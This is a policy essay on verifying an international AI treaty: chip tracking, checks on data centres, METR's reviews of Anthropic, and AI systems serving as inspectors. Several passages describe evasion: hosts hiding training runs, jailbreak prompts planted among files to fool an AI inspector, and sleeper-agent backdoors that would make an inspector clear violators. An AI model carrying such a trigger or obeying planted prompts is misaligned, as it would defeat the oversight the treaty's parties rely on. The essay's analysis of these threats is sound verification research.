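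This evidence makes Plan A's 98.5% figure look optimistic. If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, Nvidia's customer records for that third probably end at front companies. To trace 98.5% of China's chips, inspectors would have to find every legal chip and more than 95% of the smuggled ones. A treaty would help if the Chinese government acted in good faith and ordered owners to register their chips. But it would also drive dealers underground, making their sales harder to estimate. Journalists could estimate those sales only because Chinese law lets the dealers trade openly.

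Governments could test the search methods without building a secret data centre. Two teams could search the same willing country, one using only chip sales records and the other only power, heat and satellite data. Suppose the first team found 80 sites, the second found 60, and 48 sites were on both lists. If the two methods were independent, the formula biologists use to estimate fish populations would give a total of about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 sites. The teams would have found 92 between them, so about eight would have been missed by both.

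Someone hiding a site would try to defeat both methods at once, so the real number of misses would be higher. The organisers should therefore also hide a few thousand chips in one hall and the same number across dozens of small rooms. If the searchers found the hall but not the rooms, negotiators would know what size of cluster a treaty could realistically control.

### Forbidden work in declared data centres

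Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker and colleagues, sorts more than twenty possible methods into six layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Ideally, a violator would have to defeat all six layers.

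A chip could use a secret key stored inside it to sign a certificate describing the work it had done. But a government that owned the chip might extract the key and forge certificates.

Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, as MIRI's draft also proposes, would hamper training without relying on the chips' own reports. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that at 5 kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model once would take over three years (about three and a half at one byte per parameter). Ordinary training would need thousands of exchanges of roughly that size. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a small leak, which makes the defences much cheaper, but they would have to be sure that the owner had no faster hidden connection.

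A growing part of training looks like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers can take most of the computing and needs little communication between groups of chips. AI research is also hard to recognise from network traffic, because an agent writing training code sends much the same traffic as a customer's agent writing any other program.

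Inspectors could instead rerun a random sample of the declared work, which is another method in MIRI's draft. This would require the owner to save the code, data and starting state of every job. If a fraction f of the recorded chip time is false, the probability that k random checks all miss the fraud is (1 − f)^k. When 1% is false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching it. But a site with 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 operations in under three hours, which is about 0.03% of a year. Inspectors would need more than 9,000 checks to have the same chance of catching that run in a year's records.

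Two runs of the same calculation can also give slightly different results even when nobody is cheating, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector who accepts small differences gives a cheat some room to hide forbidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has an appendix on making a model's answers exactly repeatable.

Inspectors could use electricity sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done, then subtract the work accounted for in the records. The IAEA accounts for plutonium in a similar way, and both methods have the same weakness at large sites, where a small percentage error can hide a large amount. If inspectors measured a year's work at the 100,000-chip site to within 1%, the margin of error would equal the work of thirty forbidden runs.

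Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate of one or two years for the necessary equipment, while Scher estimated two to five years for chips that can reliably report on themselves. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, and think it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

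*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing as a proxy for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a better rule. A model below the limit might still be dangerous, and better equipment would not solve that problem. Even perfect verification would show only that nobody had exceeded the limit.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspectors, and IFP has since proposed a similar competition with small clusters. Computing use is too easy to account for in small clusters, so a convincing trial would use sites with at least 10,000 chips and real customers. At half of the sites, a team would run forbidden jobs of its choosing, one at a time, over several months. The remaining sites would run only permitted jobs, so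 that the organisers could count false alarms. If the inspectors missed most of the forbidden jobs, a treaty would have to switch many more chips off or accept that large owners could break the limit.

### Who did the research

Measuring computing power won't reveal whether people or AI directed a research project, but a ban on unauthorised self-improvement depends on the answer.

Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work is not much help in detecting self-improving AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered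 the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Both numbers could be roughly right, since if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

METR had found similar problems in an earlier Anthropic survey. In its May review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

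A company's own statistics can be just as hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's observation that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. An inspector would want to know what "leads" means, who chose the tasks, and whether the important ones were among the 26%.

A log of decisions would be more useful. For each experiment, it would record who or what proposed it, who designed it, when a person approved it, and who decided to continue or stop. Approval times matter because approval can be a formality. A researcher who approves 200 designs in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each. The log should also include the proposals that people rejected or changed, since a reviewer who accepts every proposal does little to direct the research.

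Inspectors could test the human reviewers by slipping in plausible but flawed proposals. If they approved nearly all of them, AI was leading the research, even if people had formally signed off on it. Inspectors could also have the laboratory work for a week without its senior researchers, then a week without its AI agents, and compare how much got done. A week is probably too short to reveal who sets the long-term direction, but it would show who does the daily work.

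### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody had intended. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the underlying data.

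Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misaligned models, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

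In November METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, with far more access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, contrary to the company's own view. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had changed the threshold since the previous edition, whereas an inspectorate could not let a developer set its own limit.

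METR also learned from its internal access what Anthropic had been training. Its report lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Someone watching the data centres from outside would probably have seen little difference if Anthropic had trained none of them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that revealing what was speeding up its AI development would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An international inspectorate would find it harder to balance secrecy against outside checking, because its members would include the countries where those competitors work.

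### Research on a few chips

Chip tracking stops working once dangerous AI needs only a few chips. If better methods cut the computing required for a given ability by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor F is:

t = log F / log r

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3). At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Work that now needs sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, would fit on one in about 2.5 years.

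A patient developer could do even better. One H100 would need 32 years for a run of 10^24 operations, so its owner would never have to register it under MIRI's timetable. But if the owner waited a little over three years for better methods, and those methods worked on a single chip, the equivalent training would take about 11 months and finish just over four years from now. Tracking is unlikely to catch anyone working at this scale. Even if inspectors could account for 99.99% of the world's chips at the end of 2025, the rest would be enough for more than a hundred clusters of sixteen.

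This arithmetic is the main reason MIRI and Helm-Burger want to restrict research as well as training. Astral Codex Ten accepts the problem but argues that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work between governments that do not trust each other, and that stopping the trend might take measures that look authoritarian. Plan A would therefore slow the trend where that is easy, and use the decade or two before academic hardware is enough to make advanced AI safe.

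The threefold rate is quite uncertain. Helm-Burger and Nesov gave estimates for the whole period since the transformer appeared in 2017. Spreading those gains evenly over the seven years to 2024 gives yearly rates to compare with the others:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 operations | Time from sixteen chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, low | 1.26 | 20 years | 12 years |
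| Nesov, high | 1.5 | 11 years | 6.5 years |
| Helm-Burger | 2.7 | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| IFP | at least 10 | 2 years or less | 1.2 years or less |

The estimates may differ partly because the higher rates may include improvements that developers make after the main training run. But the range is too wide to be useful for planning. A chip treaty could work for a generation at the lowest rate, but at the highest it would be out of date by about the time inspectors finished registering the small clusters.

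The rate may also be rising. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so better methods probably did. Suppose benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computing. If better methods supplied all of the earlier progress, at threefold a year, an acceleration of 1.9 times would raise the rate to 3^1.9, or about eightfold a year. If they supplied only half, and extra computing the rest, the rate would now be more than twentyfold a year.

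Those figures are probably too high. According to Infobae, METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

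A small secret group might benefit much less than Anthropic does. Anthropic keeps its best methods to itself, and a technique that saves a lot of computing in a huge run may save little in a small one. The leading laboratories also test new ideas on large clusters, which a treaty would restrict. But MIRI's treaty leaves existing models in use, and a small developer could train a new model on their answers, which can take far less computing than starting from scratch. The developer could also have existing models do some of the research, though running them would take more chips than having people do the same experiments.

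Governments could measure how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. They could give several teams sixteen H100s each and ask them every year to match the same model, which originally took 10^24 operations to train. Some teams would use only published methods, while others could also train on the answers of existing models. One team, working at a secure site, would have the leading laboratories' unpublished methods. The tests would have to be secret so that no team could train for them. If only the team at the secure site made fast progress, keeping methods secret would achieve much of what a research ban is for. If every team cut the computing it needed threefold each year, chip limits would work for only about four years, and governments would then have to police research or give up the limits.

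A monitoring body would need to know whether anyone can detect forbidden research. A laboratory could test this by asking some volunteers to work secretly for six months on a harmless topic that the organisers had declared forbidden, while their colleagues did normal work. Auditors would then interview everyone, read the records and try to identify the rule-breakers. If the auditors did no better than chance, enforcement would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

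## Whether AI can do the inspecting

President Trump has come closest to officially proposing AI inspectors. In September 2025 he promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system "that everyone can trust" to check whether states were obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. The promise surprised diplomats, because American governments had resisted verification of the convention since 2001. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

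### What the United States has proposed

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, one of which was "What exactly is AI?" According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), DiNanno suggested that AI could:

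- improve the yearly reports that members exchange, and help governments fill them in
- flag research that might be dangerous
- help states watch supply chains, detect an attack early and trace who was responsible
- screen DNA orders more effectively

Jean Pascal Zanders, who wrote the article and has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, objected that little of this was verification. DiNanno addressed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. The other American speakers discussed topics such as drug development and threat modelling, and sidestepped a question about how to make sure AI verification worked. Zanders seems right, because most items on the list would help a government manage its own affairs, and a dishonest government could use the same tools to write a more convincing false report.

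Eleven days before the Geneva event, the Carnegie Endowment published a more hopeful reading, Fluegel's (2025) *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Fluegel accepted that AI could not fill the gap in the convention by itself, but he urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political signal and worry less about the technical details. Even Russia had called the proposal "brilliant". He argued that Trump might support a stronger convention if it gave the United States a way to export its AI, for instance by supplying poorer members with tools for medical research and for writing their reports.

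Not much has come of that opening. At the UN committee on disarmament in 2025, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In February 2026 the United States wanted future talks on verification to cover only the ban and the duty to destroy old stocks, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many delegations wanted a wider scope. CBW Events' daily reports on the August session include the chairman's warning about viruses designed with AI but do not mention the American system.

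At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026). He also rejected international regulation of AI, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. Using AI to check laboratories differs from regulating AI, so he could support the first while rejecting the second. But other states would be unlikely to trust an AI inspector without some international rules for it.

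Researchers have gone further than the government. NTI says it is pursuing a pilot to test methods of checking compliance. SIPRI (2026) considers AI for monitoring laboratory activity and for classifying exports with both peaceful and military uses. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, a project in Hamburg called VERIBIO is training a model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If a factory secretly switched to a strain that made a harmful agent, the readings should change, which would alert inspectors without revealing the company's recipe. The work is at an early stage, and it would help only at factories that inspectors already knew about and could fit with sensors.

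### What the existing agencies use

The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, has the best published result. Its computers match signals from hundreds of stations to the earthquakes or explosions that caused them, and human analysts then correct the resulting list of events. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and his colleagues wrote a program called NET-VISA to do this matching. It estimates how likely an event is at each place, how its waves would travel and how likely each station would be to detect them, then searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals. A station that recorded nothing also counts as evidence. In a 2013 paper, the team reported that NET-VISA missed around 60% fewer events than the software the organisation then used, and found many that the analysts had missed. The organisation has since given its analysts the program as an additional aid.

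NET-VISA could learn from tens of thousands of earthquakes a year, none of them deliberately concealed. An AI that inspected laboratories would have few known biological weapons programmes to learn from, and the people who ran those programmes went to great lengths to make them look innocent.

The IAEA's cameras produce far more pictures than inspectors can look at. Ordinary review software flags frames in which something changed in a marked area, so inspectors still have to look at a lot of harmless activity. The agency and its research partners have been developing image recognition that picks out particular objects, such as the heavy casks used to move spent fuel. They have also explored using machine learning to sort satellite images and scientific papers. The agency seems to have published little about how often these tools make mistakes in real inspections.

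The OPCW started later, holding its first global conference on AI in Morocco in 2024 and inviting researchers to propose projects. One promising use is in chemical forensics, where the impurities in a sample can show how somebody made a poison. There seem to be no public data on how well AI does this in the field.

At all three agencies, a person still makes the judgement. The software helps answer narrow, predefined questions, such as whether a cask has moved. Searching the world for unknown laboratories is much harder, mainly because almost everything an inspector would look at is innocent.

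### Rare violators and false alarms

Suppose that a million sites around the world could hide a forbidden project and that ten of them do. An AI examines the records of every site. It flags 99% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites, which would be very good performance. It then raises about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged site is really a violator is:

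(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.1%

A government that accused every flagged site would be wrong 999 times in a thousand. The AI would still be valuable for choosing which sites to inspect. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW, making about 200 visits a year, would have a 0.2% chance of visiting at least one violator if it chose at random from the million sites, and about an 18% chance if it chose only from the flagged ones.

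A further check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the earlier ones. If it were equally accurate and examined only the flagged sites, it would clear 99% of the innocent ones and leave about 100 false alarms, so one alarm in eleven would be correct. Another such check would leave only one false alarm.

Real checks would probably make many of the same mistakes. A vaccine plant that works with dangerous viruses looks suspicious in satellite photographs because of its ventilation and its fences, and it looks suspicious in purchase records because of what it buys. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged sites are of this kind, and each further check flags them half the time:

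| Checks that flagged the site | Violators | Innocent sites, if mistakes are independent | Innocent sites, if 1,000 look suspicious to every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 590 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 251 |

With these partly shared mistakes, fewer than 4% of the alarms are right even after three checks. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

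Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may not help much either. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options.

Checks that rely on different kinds of evidence should share fewer mistakes. Lentzos (2025) told the UN disarmament committee in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that verification needs several layers, including declarations, consultation and sometimes visits, and that AI can add to these but not replace them. But if inspectors act only when every check indicates a violation, a cheat needs to fool just one check to avoid action.

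The quality of the records also varies from country to country. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that 74 of the 113 states that sent in reports under the convention for 2025 restricted access to them. An AI that used only public data would examine the open states most closely and might flag them most often. Members of the convention can read one another's restricted reports, so they could give their own AI the full set, but it would still have no reports from the more than 70 members that sent nothing.

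False alarms would be a much smaller problem for an AI treaty. If there were 1,000 large data centres and ten of them broke the rules, the same detector would raise about ten true alarms and ten false ones. Inspectors could visit all twenty sites in a few weeks. AI is therefore more likely to be useful for checking a short list of declared data centres than for searching the world's laboratories.

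### How reliable today's models are

Two sets of results from 2026 suggest that general-purpose models are not yet consistent enough to serve as a detector that is right 99% of the time.

In November, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They developed it from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers repeated and slightly varied each question, and gave credit only for consistently correct answers, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

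The researchers chose these questions because they are hard for AI, so they are harder than most of what an inspector would look at. An ordinary photograph of a loading dock would probably cause fewer mistakes. However, a government hiding a weapons programme would also look for material that is hard for AI. On about one question in seven, at least one repeat or small change produced a wrong answer. If the government could practise on the inspectors' model, it could rearrange a room or reword a document until it found such a change. The visual mistakes are more worrying for an agency that relies on cameras and satellites. They are weaker evidence about software trained for a single job, such as recognising fuel casks, which may be more dependable than a general model.

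Models do even worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

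An inspector has to decide whether a project is forbidden, which is often easier. A model does not need good taste in research to detect that a training run used too many operations or that a laboratory ordered smallpox genes. But MIRI's later draft would ban research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, so an inspector would have to judge where a line of work is likely to lead, which is close to what *TASTE* measures. People would not find this easy either, since the human judges disagreed with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

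The poor scores seem consistent with Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers, because those agents could see immediately from a score whether an idea had worked. An inspector rarely finds out whether a site he cleared was innocent, so neither he nor a model can learn much from the result.

### An inspector that forgets

AI may have an advantage over even an excellent human inspector because it can be deleted after reading a rival's secrets. A person cannot unlearn them, which is a large part of why states keep inspectors out.

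Suppose China suspects that an American data centre is running a forbidden training job, but the company will not show its code to Chinese officials. The two governments could agree on an AI model and install a copy on a machine inside the data centre, with no connection to the outside. The model would read all the records and output only "compliant" or "not compliant". The machine's operators would then erase the model along with everything it had read. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, in which a capable model acts as a trusted third party between people who do not want to show each other their data, with strict limits on what goes in and out and no memory kept afterwards.

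Arms controllers have tried a simpler version. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything about the weapon's design. An "information barrier" hid the radiation measurements from the inspector, who saw only a green or red light. The engineers showed that this could work, but the governments never put the system into use.

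Much of the difficulty was that each side feared a different trick. The host worried that the instrument would leak secrets, while the inspectors worried that it would show green whatever was in the container. An AI inspector would raise both fears about every part of the system:

| | What the host fears | What the other side fears |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It passes on secrets through its answers | It fails to notice certain violations |
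| Its training | Someone trained it to find the host guilty | Someone trained it to clear the host on a hidden signal |
| The hardware | A concealed transmitter or memory | A component that changes the verdict |
| The inputs | Requests for files that have nothing to do with the treaty | False or incomplete files |

The answers are the easiest part to control. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but the bits add up if inspectors can ask whatever they like. Twenty such questions, each halving the range, can pick out a secret number from about a million possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions before the inspection and limit how often anyone could ask them.

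Behaviour hidden in a model during training is a much harder problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. A host could use a similar trigger, perhaps a phrase in a maintenance log, to make an AI inspector report no violations. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing will find.

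Both governments would therefore have to watch the training and agree on the data, which would require the rivals to work on a joint project. Each government could instead bring its own model, and they could run the two side by side. But if both cheated, the Chinese model would always report a violation and the American one never would, so diplomats would still have to settle the dispute.

To guard against tampered hardware, the two sides could buy ten identical machines, choose one at random for the inspection and take the other nine apart. A single tampered machine would have only a 10% chance of being used, and if there were more than one, at least one would be among the nine. This assumes that engineers can recognise tampering. The designers of the plutonium instruments could keep the electronics simple for that reason, but an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. After the inspection,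 the host could keep the used machine, since it already knows its own secrets. At 2025 prices the eight chips in a typical server cost about $250,000, so 200 inspections a year would use up about $50 million of chips if nobody reused them. A chip treaty could afford that, though it is more than half of the OPCW's budget.

An AI inspector's greatest weakness is probably its inputs, because it can read only the files that a data centre's owner has put there. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that states could feed an AI false information or manipulate it with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules. A host could hide such prompts among thousands of ordinary documents. Inspectors would need to check the files against other evidence, such as power readings from their own sensors or sales records from suppliers. They would also have to choose for themselves which chips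 and rooms to examine. If the AI made those choices and acted on them, it would no longer be a tool in the strict sense.

If the AI inspector is erased after an inspection, nobody can question it about its findings, which also makes them harder to defend. UNSCOM persuaded the Security Council in 1995 because it could show that 17 tonnes of growth medium were missing. A bare verdict of "not compliant" would give other governments no evidence to weigh, and the accused state would say that the AI was wrong. To allow a later check, the host could keep the inspected files under seal, and the inspectors could take away a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the files. Judges whom both sides accepted could then run the same model again on the same files, or read the disputed ones themselves. That would settle some disputes, but it would let a few people see what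 the AI was supposed to keep secret.

### What a trial would have to show

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot for the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI would look for inconsistencies in members' reports and in public data, and people would follow them up. The organisers would measure whether the reports became more complete, how many questions states asked one another and resolved, how many states took part and whether users found the process fair. The pilot would be cheap and would probably improve the reports, but it could do well on all these measures without showing that the AI could find a weapons programme.

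To test whether the AI can detect violators, the organisers would have to invent some. One team could create records for 300 fictitious weapons projects and mix them with the records of real laboratories. The team should have a copy of the AI to practise evading, since a real government might steal one. If the AI caught all 300, the organisers could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 99% of similar projects. Human analysts should review a sample of the same records, because an AI that catches half of the projects may still do better than the people it would assist.

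False alarms are easier to measure, because violators are so rare that the organisers could treat every real site as innocent. If there were ten violators among a million sites, the AI could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent site in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, the organisers would have to run it on about 300,000 real sites without a false alarm. This is feasible if the AI works from records, but would be impossible if inspectors had to visit each site. An AI that failed this test could still help inspectors choose which sites to visit, provided that nobody treated its alarms as accusations.

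An AI inspector that forgets what it has seen needs to be tested by two opposing teams. The hosts would run a forbidden job and try to get the inspector to clear it. The visitors would try to smuggle out a random number that the organisers had hidden in the hosts' files. The teams should come from the intelligence services of rival states, since a failed attack by American engineers would give China no reason to trust the machine. If neither team succeeded in 300 attempts, each government could be fairly confident that such tricks would work less than 1% of the time. If only the hosts succeeded, the machine would protect secrets but could not reliably verify compliance. No state would admit a machine that let the visitors succeed, because it could be used for spying.

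## Whether states would accept the monitor

A government that is obeying a ban may still keep inspectors out because they would see things unrelated to the ban. It may also distrust whoever gives the inspectors their orders. Engineers can limit what a monitor learns, but who controls it depends on votes, budgets and courts.

### What inspectors see besides the weapon

Rivals rarely agree to end arms races, even though arms races are expensive. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states hold back because the access that proves their compliance also exposes their weaknesses.

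Their model sets two conditions for a deal. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating a bad bet. But they must not see so much that their own government would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. In a simplified version, a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors catch him. He will comply if the chance of detection, p, is high enough:

p > G / (G + L)

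If G and L are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a 90% chance. If the host can safely grant only enough access for a 70% chance, the rivals could ban a weapon that offered a modest advantage, but not one with the ninefold gain. A lasting lead in AI might be worth far more than nine times the loss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspections exposed nothing except violations, because the host could grant more access until detection was almost certain.

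States sometimes refuse inspections to hide their weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. A government might likewise refuse inspectors to hide that it had fallen behind in AI, and its rival would probably assume that it was cheating.

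### Missiles, pathogens and chips

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that how hard a technology is to inspect depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to enter facilities. If the technology is also widely used, they will see much more there than the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

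In a study of 24 technologies, missiles changed category as their launch sites became easier to distinguish from space-launch sites. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site because the Soviet Union used the same rockets for both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like space-launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits that they could check by satellite.

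Nuclear plants are hard to tell apart from weapons plants but have little to do with the rest of a country's military. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear companies, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

| | Telling forbidden from permitted use | How widely used | What states have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
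| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy | Little | Limits checked by satellite, later also by inspectors |
| Uranium and plutonium plants | Hard | Little | Regular inspections |
| Pathogens and biotechnology | Hard | Widely | A ban without inspectors |
| AI chips, if inspectors only count them | Fairly easy at large sites | Widely | Nothing yet |
| AI chips, if inspectors check what they compute | Hard | Widely | Nothing yet |

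Vaynman and Volpe put AI itself in the dead zone. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they call an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed" when applied to the most general models. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's army, but checking a model could expose methods that the country uses in many weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe did not classify chips, because their study leaves out components such as microprocessors. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, places large computing clusters somewhere between missiles and biology. Chips would be closer to missiles if a treaty only required counting them, but a limit on training also requires inspectors to check what the chips compute.

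States have sometimes accepted inspections of widely used technology, such as the OPCW's visits to chemical factories. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to armies having few uses for chemical weapons, which meant that visits threatened trade secrets more than military ones. Commercial vaccine plants may be similar. If so, governments might accept inspectors there long before they opened their biological defence laboratories, which American negotiators were anxious to protect in 2001. An inspectorate limited to commercial plants would miss a military programme, but it would gain experience.

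### How much doubt is acceptable

Even full access would leave some doubt, and governments, not scientists, have to decide how much to tolerate. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States, which had earlier wanted about twenty, would accept no fewer than seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Both governments also knew that inspectors could spy.

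A rough calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose tremors to investigate at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A seismologist could have calculated both figures, but seismology could not determine what chance of detection was high enough.

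Opponents of a treaty can exploit that gap. Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley describes how critics of the nuclear test ban argued that a country could hide a test by muffling the explosion in an underground cavity. The method was real, but the critics assumed the easiest conditions for cheating and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a country that got caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents presenting every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify a limit.

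He suggests that rivals test the equipment together before their positions harden. They would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test for, have other teams repeat the tests, and publish how uncertain the results are without explaining how to evade detection. An international group of scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, and the CTBTO later used many of its ideas. That work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

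### Separating the signal from the secret

AI could help inspectors notice a forbidden training run in power readings, satellite pictures and reports of chip use. But the same analysis could reveal to a rival things it has no right to know. Daley gives the example of routine compliance reports, which might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state also has to worry that a rival will store data today and analyse it in five years with a better model.

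Sending less data makes cheating easier. A weekly total of chip use might show a rival when a laboratory began a big project. A yearly total would hide the schedule, but inspectors might not learn of a forbidden run until many months later. Daley thinks this can become a vicious circle, in which a government that fears spying restricts the data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. A better monitor could therefore make a treaty harder to agree.

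His remedy is "filterability". The equipment should report whether the host is complying and as little else as possible. The host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles reached a similar arrangement. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. American engineers later devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments signed even though they knew some violations might escape notice.

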